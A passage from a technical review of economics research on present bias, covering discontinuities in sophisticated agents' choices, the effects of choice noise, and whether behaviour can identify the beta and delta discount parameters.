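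When savings earn 7 percent a year, the household tends to accumulate wealth, and with β = 0.5 the solution almost never settles, so the spending rule can change drastically from one round of backward induction to the next. Shorter steps widen the range of wealth over which the solution settles, but the problem remains above that range. Even in the baseline, Laibson and Maxted expect jumps at high enough wealth for any fixed step, because a shock of a given size hardly matters to a very rich household. They think risky investments would reduce this problem, since gains and losses would then grow with wealth.

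Without any shocks, shortening the time step may not shrink the jumps at all. Laibson and Maxted show this with a household that has no income and lives off a fixed stock of wealth, with β = 0.4, δ = 0.95 and logarithmic utility. In one equilibrium, which is smooth, the household spends the same fraction of its wealth every period. In others, which follow the logic of Krusell and Smith's staircases, spending has a sawtooth pattern, rising one for one with wealth, dropping, and rising again.

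With annual steps, spending falls by 48 percent at each drop in these equilibria. With steps of a ten-thousandth of a year, which is less than an hour, it falls by 50 percent. The drops also get closer together as the steps get shorter. Between any level of wealth and twice that level, there are about eight drops with annual steps and about 780 with steps of a hundredth of a year. An analyst who had to allow for every equilibrium therefore could not remove the drops by shortening the step. One who used backward induction from a distant last period would never see them, because that method selects the smooth equilibrium here.

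The argument for short steps also depends on present bias operating over hours or days. Laibson and Maxted point out that the argument may not apply to governments, whose present bias may span a whole term of office.

### Choosing β so that the model can be solved

Before this remedy was available, researchers had to get around the jumps in other ways. Some added noise to the household's finances, and some used two-period models, which are too short for the problem to build up. Others changed the preferences.

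In 1998, Laibson, Repetto and Tobacman simulated retirement saving by sophisticated households and set β to 0.85. They wrote that they would have preferred about 0.6, which Laibson had used before, because most experiments at the time suggested that people discount the coming year by at least 40 percent. But at 0.6 the households' spending rules were full of reversals and jumps. Strong irregularities appeared only when β was below 0.8, so the researchers chose 0.85.

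With δ close to 1, this choice makes households discount the coming year by about 15 percent instead of 40. Laibson, Repetto and Tobacman disclosed it, so readers could allow for it. But anyone who later took 0.85 as a typical value for β would have relied on a number based more on how the simulation behaved than on evidence about people.

Later work mostly kept β low and assumed that households are naive. A naive household sees no reason to manipulate its later selves, so its spending rule doesn't have these jumps. Laibson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Discount Functions with Consumption Choices over the Lifecycle*, did the same and said they assumed naivety for computational simplicity. They also used annual steps for computational reasons. Their model follows households from age 20 to 90, with credit cards, retirement savings and uncertain income, and they had to solve it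 again for every candidate set of parameters. Two-week steps would have required about 25 times as many periods.

The model best reproduces sixteen facts about American households whose head finished high school but not college when β = 0.53, δ = 0.99 and risk aversion is 1.9. For each of four age groups, the facts are the share of households with credit card debt, the average size of the debt, and the average wealth of households with and without it. In the model, the low β explains why people borrow on cards at a real interest rate of 11 percent, and the high δ explains why the same people build up wealth for retirement. With β fixed at 1, the model can match the wealth or the debt, but not both.

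Assuming that households are fully naive removes the jumps, but the results still depend on the time step. In Laibson and Maxted's model, a fully naive household with β = 0.5 and annual steps has a smooth spending rule, but its error relative to the continuous-time answer is 0.339, slightly more than the sophisticated household's 0.319. Partial naivety doesn't reliably remove the jumps, because a household that foresees some of its future bias still has a reason to act against it.

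### What the estimates mean

Laibson and colleagues also estimated a sophisticated version of their model, so we can check how much the assumption of naivety matters. The search was too fragile to estimate risk aversion together with β and δ, so they fixed risk aversion at each of four values and estimated β and δ for each. The misfit columns show how far the model was from the sixteen facts; lower numbers are better.

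| Assumed risk aversion | β if naive | β if sophisticated | Misfit if naive | Misfit if sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 133 | 161 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 92 | 101 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 77 | 54 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 85 | 68 |

All eight estimates of β are well below 1, so the finding that these households are present-biased does not depend on whether they are assumed to be naive. The size of the bias is less certain. With risk aversion of 2 or 3, the two assumptions give nearly the same β, but with risk aversion of 1 (logarithmic utility, a common choice), one gives 0.31 and the other 0.78. An analyst using logarithmic utility would therefore describe the same households as severely or mildly present-biased depending on an assumption made to simplify the computation.

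Laibson and colleagues warn against treating the lowest misfit, 54, as strong evidence that these households are sophisticated. When households are sophisticated, the misfit can jump as the parameters change, as the likelihood did in the film problem. A search may therefore find a low value by chance, and the usual standard errors don't apply.

In defence of assuming naivety, they say that data of this kind can't do much to tell the two types apart. Maxted proves a strong version of this in continuous time, for households that never hit a borrowing limit. A sophisticated household with present-bias parameter β spends exactly as much as a fully naive one whose parameter is

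((ρ − (1 − β))/ρ)^ρ

With risk aversion of 2, a sophisticated household with β = 0.5 is indistinguishable from a naive one with β = 0.56. With logarithmic utility, the two values of β are equal. So under Maxted's assumptions, a researcher can assume naivety for convenience and convert the estimated β afterwards.

The conversion doesn't match the estimates from the annual model, however. At risk aversion of 2, a naive β of 0.53 should correspond to a sophisticated β of about 0.46, but the annual model gave 0.57. The two models differ in more than their time steps, since the annual one has firm credit limits and δ was re-estimated. The difference of 0.11 is also no larger than the standard error of the naive estimate. Still, the sophisticated β should have been lower than the naive one and was higher instead, which is a reason not to use the formula where its assumptions fail.

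Borrowing limits alone can make the conversion unreliable. *Who saves more, the naive or the sophisticated agent?* (Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper, 2024) proves that in simple models without income risk or borrowing limits, the sophisticated person saves more than the naive one when risk aversion is above 1, less when it is below 1, and the same amount when utility is logarithmic. It also shows that this rule no longer holds once income is risky or borrowing is limited.

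The three-period example shows how this can distort an estimate of β. Its utility is logarithmic, but the person can't borrow. With 4.42, the sophisticated person saves 1.21, the same as a naive person with the same β. With 4.41, the sophisticated person saves only 0.80, while the naive person still saves about 1.2. An analyst who assumed this person was naive would correctly infer β = 0.5 from the first choice but β = 0.39 from the second. The analyst couldn't detect the mistake from the data, because a naive person with β = 0.39 would also save 0.80.

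The estimate of β also depends on the length of the model's time step. Laibson and colleagues expect that with shorter periods, values of β closer to 1 would be enough to explain the credit card debt. The effect can be small when spending is smooth. For example, with a true β of 0.4 and very short periods, the household that lives off a fixed stock of wealth and follows the smooth equilibrium spends 12.0 percent of its wealth in a year. An analyst using annual steps would infer β = 0.385. Nobody has reported how far the estimate would move in the full model with credit cards and retirement savings.

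Estimates of risk aversion also depend on the model. An NBER version of the same study reports β = 0.50 and risk aversion of 1.3, while the version published in 2024 reports β = 0.53 and risk aversion of 1.9. In a model with sophisticated households, a change in risk aversion of that size could determine whether there are serious jumps at all.

An estimate of β obtained in this way makes one particular model fit the data, and it may not fit when used in another. Suppose a value learner took β = 0.53 from the naive annual model and used it to predict the choices of sophisticated households, keeping the annual steps. That estimate is well below 0.8, in the range that Laibson, Repetto and Tobacman avoided in 1998 because their simulated households behaved so strangely there.

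## Do noise and differences between people smooth the jumps away?

The people in the film and tariff examples mostly choose without error, so a small change in β either leaves their behaviour as it was or flips it. Real people get distracted, misjudge things, and feel more like working on some days than on others. Softmax choice allows for this by giving each option a probability, which can change gradually with β. Large enough income shocks had a similar effect in the saving models.

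Softmax removes the jumps if each self expects the later selves to be noisy too. The predicted probabilities then change smoothly with β, though sometimes very steeply. If only the current choice is noisy, and the agent expects its later selves to choose without noise, some jumps remain however much noise there is.

### Noise that the agent expects

Evans and colleagues use a model in which every self chooses by softmax and a sophisticated agent knows this. O'Donoghue and Rabin's film example has no noise, but adding it takes only a few steps. Suppose the last film is worth 13, β = 0.59 and s = 0.5.

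- The Saturday 3 self compares a cost of 8 now with 0.59 × 13 = 7.67. It slightly prefers to wait, and writes with probability 0.34. The expected cost from that date on is 11.30.
- The Saturday 2 self compares 5 with 0.59 × 11.30 = 6.66 and writes with probability 0.97. The expected cost is now 5.22.
- The Saturday 1 self compares 3 with 0.59 × 5.22 = 3.08 and writes with probability 0.54.

Without noise, waiting would have a disutility of only 2.95 for the Saturday 1 self, so that self would wait. With noise, the small risk that the Saturday 2 self will not write is enough to make writing on Saturday 1 the better option. At β = 0.61 the probability of writing on Saturday 1 is 0.60, so noise has reduced the jump from 0 to 1 to a change of six percentage points. With a tenth of the noise, s = 0.05, the probability rises from 0.27 to 0.73.

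The table gives the probability of a report on Saturday 1 at other values of β. In its last column, only the current choice is noisy.

| β | No noise | s = 0.05, expected | s = 0.5, expected | s = 0.5, current choice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 0.38 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| 0.39 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
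| 0.59 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 0.61 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.62 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The reversal remains in every column. As β rises, the person becomes more likely to write on the first Saturday, then less likely, then more likely again.

The same amount of noise also smooths some switches much more than others. With s = 0.05, the probability climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 over a change in β of about 0.044 at the switch at β = 0.6. At the switch near 0.385, it falls from 0.9 to 0.1 while β rises by only 0.0013, so no analyst could tell the curve from a jump, even though it is continuous. There the Saturday 1 self is reacting to a change in the Saturday 2 self's choice, and that change is worth about three units to it, or sixty times the noise scale.

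The expected kind of noise turns the gap in the inferred utilities into a dip. Suppose again that the analyst knows that β = 0.59 and s = 0.5, but not the value x of the last film. The likelihood of a report on Saturday 1 is 0.85 at x = 6.8, 0.57 at x = 11 and 0.89 at x = 18. If every x from 0 to 20 was equally likely beforehand, values between 8.47 and 13.56, which exact choice would rule out, now get 27 percent of the posterior probability. The posterior mean no longer contradicts the data, but it is still a poor summary of them because, at 12.4, it lies almost exactly where the dip is deepest.

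### Noise on the current choice only

Skalse and Abate add noise only to the current choice, as in the gym example. So their sophisticated agent values each option as if all its later selves will choose without noise. Their noisy naive agent values each option by the best plan that could follow it.

Softmax removes the jumps for the naive agent, because the value of the best available plan changes continuously as β changes. For the sophisticated agent, the value of waiting can jump, and applying softmax to that value doesn't remove the jump. With x = 13 and s = 0.5, the value of waiting to the Saturday 1 self is −5 when β is just below 0.385 and −1.92 when it is just above, so the probability of writing on Saturday 1 drops from 0.98 to 0.10.

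This kind of noise even produces jumps that don't appear when choice is error-free. At β = 0.615 and β = 0.625 the later selves change their plans, but an error-free Saturday 1 self writes in any case. If that self is noisy, its probability of writing depends on how strongly it prefers writing, and this probability jumps from 0.54 to 0.98 at β = 0.615 and back to 0.56 at β = 0.625.

The likelihood of x has the same jumps. At β = 0.59, it climbs to 0.98 as x approaches 8.47, drops abruptly to 0.48, stays there until x reaches 13.56, and then jumps to 0.97. An optimiser or sampler would therefore still have to cross two discontinuities.

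If later selves always choose their best option, ties become a problem again. Skalse and Abate prove that two plans can both be equilibria yet give the first self's options different values, and that a half-and-half mix of the two may not be an equilibrium. In their example, rewards delayed by zero, one and two steps have the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The first self can take a reward of 1/2 immediately or pass the decision on. The second self can then take 1 immediately or wait one step for 2. The second self is indifferent, since half of 2 is 1, but the first self prefers the delayed reward, because it values the 1 at 1/2 and the 2 at 2/3.

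If the second self would wait, the first self should pass the decision on. If the second self would take the 1, the first self is indifferent, so taking the 1/2 is also an equilibrium. Averaging the two plans makes passing the decision on worth 7/12, which is more than 1/2, but the first self still takes the 1/2 half the time, which is no longer a best response.

Skalse and Abate assume that an indifferent self picks each of its best options with equal probability. They prove that this gives every option a unique value whenever the number of steps is bounded. But the rule is a convention, and predictions at a tie depend on it. With s = 0.1, their first self passes the decision on with probability 0.70 under the equal-chances rule, 0.84 if the second self would wait, and 0.50 if it would not. The rule also doesn't smooth the jumps. In the film problem, the probability is 0.98 on one side of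 β = 5/13, 0.72 at exactly that value, and 0.10 on the other side.

Skalse and Abate leave open which of their models best fits human behaviour. Their noisy sophisticated agent foresees its present bias perfectly but doesn't foresee its mistakes at all. That might describe someone who knows they procrastinate but doesn't expect to be distracted. The version in Evans and colleagues is a more consistent model of an agent that predicts its later behaviour correctly.

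### Mistakes, passing tastes and a varying β

In the economic version of softmax, the noise comes from *taste shocks* rather than mistakes. These are passing influences that the agent sees and the analyst doesn't. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares this version with the machine learning one.

Reading the noise as error or as passing tastes gives the same formula for a single choice, but the two readings can lead a sophisticated agent to different forecasts. If later noise is error, the earlier self sees it only as a risk. If it reflects passing tastes, the later self will tend to exercise on days when exercise is less of a burden, and the earlier self counts that as a benefit. In the gym example with β = 1/2, s = 1 and a benefit of 30, the agent buys the membership with probability 0.71 if it expects errors and 0.76 if it expects taste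 shocks that average zero. In the film example at β = 0.59 and 0.61, the two readings differ by less than 0.01.

Third, β itself may vary from one occasion to the next. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, by Apesteguia and Ballester, shows that when noise is added in the standard way to models of risk and time preference, the probability of choosing an option can fall as a parameter moves in its favour, which can bias estimates. For choices under risk, *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) describes the alternative they recommend, making the preference parameter random. This prevents the problem when there are two options, though the case with more options is subtler.

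For a sophisticated agent, a random β smooths the prediction, but the probability of acting can still fall and then rise as β increases, because each self's choice depends on what it expects later selves to do. Suppose each self draws its own β from a range 0.2 wide and expects later selves to do the same. The probability of writing on Saturday 1 is then 0.79 when the range is centred on 0.3, zero when it is centred on 0.5, and 1 when it is centred on 0.7.

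### Does noise leave only one equilibrium?

When there is a last period, random taste shocks smooth the jumps away, at least as far as the analyst can observe. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study sophisticated agents with β-δ preferences and continuous taste shocks. Backward induction gives a unique plan except where a self is exactly indifferent. Because the shocks are continuous, exact indifference has probability zero, so the choice probabilities are unique and no tie-breaking rule is needed.

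When there is no last period, Abbring and colleagues prove only that an equilibrium exists. The equilibrium is a rule that every self follows and that depends on the current state but not on the date. Each forecast of the later selves' choice probabilities leads to a best response with its own choice probabilities. Because the shocks are continuous, these probabilities change continuously with the forecast. A standard fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one forecast matches the choice probabilities it leads to, but there may be several.

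Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* that an equilibrium exists for general discount functions when the number of states is finite. They used an agent that gets a bonus for randomising. As the bonus shrinks to zero, a sequence of these noisy equilibria approaches an equilibrium of the original problem, though possibly one in which the agent's selves still randomise.

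Cao and Wang show that the noisy equilibrium is unique if discounting is strong enough, with less noise requiring stronger discounting. Their result covers β-δ preferences, but estimates usually put δ close to 1, so a realistic model with modest noise may well not meet the condition. Such a model could still have a unique equilibrium, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

In the electricity tariff example, whether the jumps disappear can depend on the amount of noise. Switching takes 10 units of effort and saves 1 unit a day, and β = 0.8. Without noise or a deadline, there are three non-random equilibria, in which the person switches on day 1, day 2 or day 3. With noise, every self chooses by softmax and expects the others to do so.

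With a noise scale of s = 0.05, all three equilibria survive almost unchanged. Each self prefers its part in the plan by at least 0.4 units, eight times the noise scale, so it hardly ever deviates. With s = 0.5, the preferences are too weak to sustain a three-day pattern. Only one equilibrium remains, in which every self switches with probability 0.43. The arbitrary effect of a distant deadline also disappears, since the person switches on day 1 with probability 0.43 whether the deadline is on day 20 or day 21.

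An analyst might instead require the agent to follow the same rule every day, as Abbring and colleagues do. In this example, that leaves one equilibrium at any noise level. As s shrinks towards zero, the daily probability approaches 0.4, the randomising equilibrium from the version without noise. So the requirement selects the equilibrium that O'Donoghue and Rabin set aside.

### Pooling data from many people

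Economists often study whole populations, where jumps matter much less. Suppose x = 13 for everyone, nobody makes mistakes, and β is spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.7. Half the population writes on Saturday 1 and half on Saturday 2. If everybody's β rose by 0.01, the share writing on Saturday 1 would rise from 50 to 55 percent. Each person's behaviour still flips at β = 0.6, but a small rise in β takes only some people past that point.

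For many purposes, it is enough to know the share of each type in the population. *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models* estimates these shares in rural Orissa, India, from people's choices about insecticide-treated bed nets, and finds that a little over two thirds of the sample are time-inconsistent. A health programme could use such an estimate to predict demand without knowing each household's type.

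A value learner that serves one person does need to know that person's β. The distribution of β in the population gives it a better prior than an arbitrary one, but averaging over this prior is the same calculation as averaging over the analyst's uncertainty. If the person does the report on Saturday 1, a film value of 11 still gets half the support of 7 or 17, however often the same person repeats the choice.

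Pooling can also make differences between people look like noise within each person. Suppose half the population has β = 0.55 and the other half β = 0.65. An analyst who assumed that everyone had β = 0.6 and a little noise would reproduce the 50–50 split but wrongly conclude that each person was nearly indifferent. A second month of data would show the mistake, because half the people would write on Saturday 1 both times, while the analyst's model predicts a quarter. Abbring and colleagues likewise make the general point that persistence the model can't explain may be a sign of unobserved differences between people.

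### The noise scale is an assumption too

The dip in the likelihood of x depends on how much noise the analyst assumes. The next table gives the probability of a report on Saturday 1 at β = 0.59, when every self expects later selves to be noisy.

| Noise scale | x = 6.8 | x = 8 | x = 11 | x = 13 | x = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| s = 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
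| s = 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| s = 1 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| s = 2 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

With no noise there are two separate ranges. At s = 0.5 there are two peaks, and at s = 2 the likelihood is practically flat from 10 upward. An analyst could get a well-behaved posterior by assuming enough noise, but the posterior at s = 2 is smooth because the model makes the choice only slightly better than a coin toss, so the date provides little information about x.

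Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, stress that inferring preferences from noisy choices requires assumptions about the structure of the noise, so the noise and the preferences cannot be tested separately. They show that data on how long people take to choose can replace those assumptions. Response times would help less in the film problem. They might show that the Saturday 1 self clearly preferred to write, but that is true over most of both ranges of x.

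Evans and colleagues treat the noise scale as unknown and give it a prior, which helps, but the inference still depends on assumptions about noise. In one of their examples, a person eats at a doughnut shop in two episodes and at a vegetarian café in one. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café and twice gave in to temptation. This probability rises as they lower the prior probability of high noise. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and has to attribute one of the three episodes to noise.

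More data can also bring the peaks back. With s = 0.5, one report on Saturday 1 makes x = 11 about two thirds as probable as x = 6.8. After twelve such reports in a row, x = 11 is only about 1/120 as probable as x = 6.8, and the posterior again has two well-separated regions.

However, a noisy person will probably miss the first Saturday at least once in a year, and the date they write the report that month is very informative. If x is 6.8, a person who misses the first Saturday leaves the report until the last one 88 percent of the time. If x is 18, this happens less than 1 percent of the time, because the later selves would write to save the last film. Without noise, the person would write on the first Saturday every month and the analyst would never see what the later selves do.

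## Can behaviour pin down the discount parameters, and which observations help?

The switches would matter much less if an analyst could measure a person's β first. At β = 0.59, a report on Saturday 1 leaves two separate ranges for the last film, but at β = 0.8 it leaves a single range, everything from 3.75 up. An analyst who could show that β was close to 0.8 could therefore ignore the gap between the two ranges. But the analyst has to infer β and the utilities from the same choices, so an error in one estimate can conceal an error in the other.

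### Any discounting fits, with the right utilities

Abbring and colleagues prove that, in their model of sophisticated agents, a change in the utilities can offset any change in β or δ. Suppose the analyst knows the distribution of the taste shocks and the exact probability of every choice in every state, and fixes the utility of one option at zero. Then for any β and δ, exactly one set of utilities for the other options reproduces those probabilities.

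The proof constructs those utilities by working backwards from the last period. In that period there is no future, so the odds of each choice give its utility directly. The analyst can then calculate the value of reaching the last period in each state. One period earlier, the odds reflect immediate utility plus a discounted future value. The analyst calculates that discounted value using the chosen β and δ, subtracts it, and treats the remainder as immediate utility. The same step is repeated back to the first period. Because this procedure works for any choice of β and δ, a perfect fit is no evidence for the values chosen.

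The gym example shows this. Suppose a member with s = 1 exercises on 27 percent of visits, so the log odds of exercising are about −1. If the disutility of effort is 16, δ = 1 and the benefit is b, then βb − 16 = −1, so b = 15/β. A benefit of 30 with β = 0.5 therefore fits the behaviour as well as a benefit of 15 with β = 1, and observing more visits can't distinguish them.

The result also holds when there is no last period, because the observed choice probabilities already show what the later selves do, as in two-step estimation.

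### Situations that differ only in their future

To narrow down the discount parameters further, the analyst needs an assumption about utilities. Abbring and colleagues use *exclusion restrictions*, which are assumptions that an action has the same immediate utility in two states but leads to different futures. If people choose differently in the two states, the difference must come from how much they care about the future.

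Suppose the member's health insurer sometimes offers a reward worth 4 units, paid in the next period, for a completed workout. The reward raises the total benefit from 30 to 34, and the member exercises on 73 percent of visits instead of 27 percent. The log odds rise from −1 to 1. The effort of 16 is the same with or without the reward, so it cancels in the comparison and leaves 2 = βδ × 4. The product βδ is therefore 0.5, regardless of the level of effort.

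This comparison can't separate β from δ, because a reward one period away is always multiplied by both. The analyst also needs a decision with at least two periods after it. When deciding whether to buy the membership, the first self multiplies the effort by βδ and the later benefit by βδ², so it discounts the benefit relative to the effort by δ. The self at the gym discounts it by βδ. In Abbring and colleagues' three-period example, a pair of states in period 2 gives βδ. A pair in period 1 then gives an equation in which δ is the only unknown, and dividing βδ by δ gives β.

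With more periods, each restriction still gives one polynomial equation in β and δ, whose coefficients come only from the observed choices and how often one state follows another. Each extra future period adds another round of discounting, which raises the polynomial's degree. Two restrictions give two curves, and the values of β and δ that fit the data are the points where the curves cross.

Curves like these can cross more than once. If the last period is T and the restrictions apply in periods ta and tb, there are at most (T − ta)(T − tb) solutions. With ten periods and both restrictions in period 1, the maximum is 81. Without a last period, it is J², where J is the number of states. These limits include solutions that make no economic sense, such as a negative β, so the number of meaningful solutions may be much smaller. If there are none, the model is rejected. If the two equations have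 a common factor, however, there are infinitely many solutions.

Each solution comes with its own utilities, because the recipe above works for every β and δ. Three crossings would give a value learner three different accounts of what the person wants, all of which fit the behaviour perfectly. Further restrictions can eliminate some of them if the analyst can find more pairs of states that really have the same immediate utility.

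### What a million simulated agents reveal

The algebra assumes that the analyst knows the choice probabilities exactly. To test their method with estimated probabilities, Abbring and colleagues simulated a problem with three periods and six states, with true values β = 0.80 and δ = 0.50. Given the exact probabilities, the method recovered both values. They then drew 100 data sets, with a million agents in the simulation, and estimated β and δ from each.

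The estimates scattered along the curve βδ = 0.40, so the method recovered the product fairly well but separated the two parameters poorly. The curve includes the true values, but also β = 0.5 with δ = 0.8 and β = 1 with δ = 0.4. When Abbring and colleagues fitted an exponential model to the same kind of data, they got a δ of 0.40, which showed no sign of present bias.

β and δ are hard to estimate separately because they enter the equations almost interchangeably. Their roles differ in only one term, which contains βδ², and in a finite sample that term tends to correlate with the others. A plot of the misfit against the two parameters has a long, curved valley with no clear lowest point.

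A value learner sometimes needs to know β and δ separately, not just their product. A person with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 and another with β = 0.625 and δ = 0.8 both have βδ = 0.5, so they behave identically at the gym if the benefit is 30. But a membership that forced its owner to exercise would be worth 6 to the first person on the day of purchase and 3 to the second. An assistant deciding whether to arrange such a membership would need to know which person it was serving.

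The simulation used only one set of parameters, with a δ far lower than most estimates. More patient agents would give more weight to later periods, which might make the parameters easier to separate. When time steps are short, an analyst can reasonably assume that δ is about 1, so the product βδ is about equal to β. But in this simulation, that assumption would have given a β of 0.40, half the true value.

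Abbring and colleagues also applied the method to household margarine purchases, taking their exclusion restrictions from the prices of rival brands. Today's price of brand B doesn't change the pleasure of eating brand A, but it helps predict tomorrow's prices, which matter to someone about to become loyal to brand A. The problem had 120 states (30 price combinations times four loyalty states) and 3,400 usable pairs.

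The paper still states that β and δ were hard to separate there too, but it omits the estimates. Daljord, who computed them, died in June 2020. The surviving authors can't currently access the data, and nobody has cleared the results for release. An earlier exponential model of the same purchases gave a δ of 0.41 per week. That might be the product of a low β and a δ near 1, or shoppers may hardly think ahead when buying margarine.

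### Bed nets and mammograms

The most ambitious application with published estimates is Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi's study of bed nets in rural India, *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*. They asked households how likely malaria was with and without a treated net, and based their exclusion restriction on the answers. Two households in the same circumstances give up the same thing today when they buy a net, but the one that thinks the net prevents more malaria expects a larger benefit later.

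As in the three-period example, Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi first find βδ and then use first-period choices to find δ. This works for sophisticated households because they predict their later choices using βδ, which the analyst already knows. Naive households predict them using δ alone, so without further assumptions the data give only bounds. For their estimates, the researchers assume that every type has the same δ.

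They estimate that about half of the households are naive, with a β of 0.06, and a sixth are sophisticated, with a β of 0.16. At β = 0.16, a future benefit of 100 justifies an immediate cost of no more than 16. Values this low could mean that these households are overwhelmingly focused on the present, or that the estimates also reflect some other obstacle to buying a net.

In contrast to the results of Abbring and colleagues, simulations by Mahajan and colleagues recover the time preferences well from samples about as large as theirs. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that the data on beliefs may be part of the reason. But their method assumes that beliefs don't directly affect how people feel today. If a household that expects malaria is already worried, and buying a net relieves the worry at once, some of what looks like concern for the future is a response to an immediate benefit.

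An earlier attempt, *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Fang and Wang, 2010), led to a dispute. It studied why women put off mammograms and reported evidence of both present bias and naivety. The version published in 2015 included a proof that, with enough exclusion restrictions, almost every data set the model could produce would determine β, δ and the degree of naivety.

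Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed that Fang and Wang's proof does not establish that behaviour pins down the discount parameters. The proof relies on having more equations than unknowns, in which case a standard theorem implies that almost no conceivable data set fits any parameter values. Fang and Wang inferred that a data set the model did produce must fit only the true values. But every data set the model can produce is one of the rare exceptions that the theorem does not cover.

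One of the comment's examples shows the error. Suppose a model has two unknowns, a₁ and a₂, and predicts three measurements, each equal to a₁ + a₂. Almost no set of three numbers fits the model, because all three must be equal. When they are equal, they determine the sum but not a₁ or a₂ separately, even though there are three equations for two unknowns.

The discount parameters could still be identified even though the proof is faulty. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov think their own results confirm identification in a related model of welfare benefits, and possibly in Fang and Wang's model too. But their simulation suggests that the estimates might be imprecise even with a valid proof.

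### What the date of a finished task reveals

All these methods assume that the analyst knows the shape of the noise. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, show how much can depend on that assumption. They consider a task with a deadline, such as paying a parking fine. Each day the person draws a new cost of doing the task from the same distribution and decides whether to do it or wait. The analyst knows the exact probability that someone who hasn't finished yet will finish on each day, but not the distribution of costs.

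A person who delays a task may be present-biased, or may be sensibly waiting for a day when the task is less trouble. Heidhues and Strack prove that the probability of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches, whatever β and δ are. They also prove the converse for sophisticated and fully naive people. For any such pattern and any β and δ, some distribution of costs reproduces the pattern exactly, so the completion dates alone provide no information about β.

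In one example, a fine is due within 30 days. A time-consistent person and a sophisticated person with β = 0.8 have somewhat different cost distributions, but their probabilities of paying never differ by more than half a percentage point. On the last day, both pay with a probability of just over 73 percent, so a last-minute rush is not evidence of present bias in this model.

An analyst who assumes a shape for the distribution of payoffs gets an estimate, but it depends on that shape. Heidhues and Strack illustrate this with a time-consistent person who has five periods to finish a task and whose payoffs follow a uniform distribution. The analyst knows δ, the exact probabilities, and the mean and standard deviation of the payoffs, and assumes the person is sophisticated.

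| Shape the analyst assumes | Estimated β (the truth is 1) |
|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.64 |
| Extreme value | 0.57 |

Softmax choice between two options uses the logistic shape. The analyst can hardly detect a problem from the fit, because the normal and logistic shapes reproduce the probabilities almost perfectly. In one variation, where the person really was present-biased, the estimates eventually moved further from the truth as the analyst observed more periods.

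Even a series of deadlines may not pin down β. Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023), in *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, simulated a task with deadlines on days 20, 40 and 60 and a further penalty for missing each one. Lowering β from 1 to 0.8 made people slower to act, but also reducing the largest possible effort cost by about a quarter restored the original pattern almost exactly. This happened even though they assumed a simple shape for the cost distribution, which should have made β easier to identify.

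Their explanation is that a nearby deadline both brings the penalty closer and leaves fewer days that might be convenient. They recommend looking for cases where effort and money vary independently. A present-biased person reacts more strongly to extra effort today than to an equally unwelcome fine that arrives later, while a time-consistent person with δ near 1 reacts about equally to both.

The negative result is specific to a fixed task with an unknown distribution of costs. Wang, Weiergraeber and Xiao (2023), in *Identification of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, assume that the shape of the noise is known and that the immediate utility of each action stays the same over time. They consider decisions with a permanent exit, such as dropping out of school, which ends the problem and leaves nothing after it to discount. Comparing the odds of exit in neighbouring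 periods removes the constant utilities and leaves only the changing value of the future. For a sophisticated agent, four consecutive periods are enough to find β and δ, even if the analyst never sees the last period. The method does well in simulations, but the simulated noise presumably had the shape that the method assumes.

Heidhues and Strack suggest instead asking people each day how much they would pay to keep the option of finishing later. If people delay because they hope for a day when the task is easier, the option should lose value quickly as the remaining chances run out. If they delay because they are impatient, its value should fall more slowly. In their example, where the true β is 1, five days of answers are consistent with any β between 0.82 and 1.28, even if the analyst knows δ. Twenty days of answers give a precise estimate of β if δ is known, but if δ is unknown, a β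 of 0.84 still fits.

### Asking in advance and again on the day

Experimenters can create the contrast that ordinary data rarely contain. In the example of the person with β = 0.8 who had to choose between seven hours of work on 1 April and a longer stint on 15 April, an experimenter could vary the length of the later stint. In February the person is indifferent when both stints are seven hours, because β applies to both dates. On 1 April they are indifferent when the later stint is 8.75 hours. Dividing 7 by 8.75 gives their β of 0.8. The experimenter doesn't need to know how unpleasant an hour of work is, as long as every hour is equally unpleasant.

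Abbring and colleagues think future work should focus on this change of mind. Their exclusion restrictions capture it only indirectly, through long chains of expected choices.

Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, ran a three-day online experiment that 115 people completed. Participants decided how many typing tasks to do on each day at various wages, sometimes in advance and sometimes on the day itself. They also predicted their later decisions. All payments came on the third day, so the effort could be immediate while the money was not.

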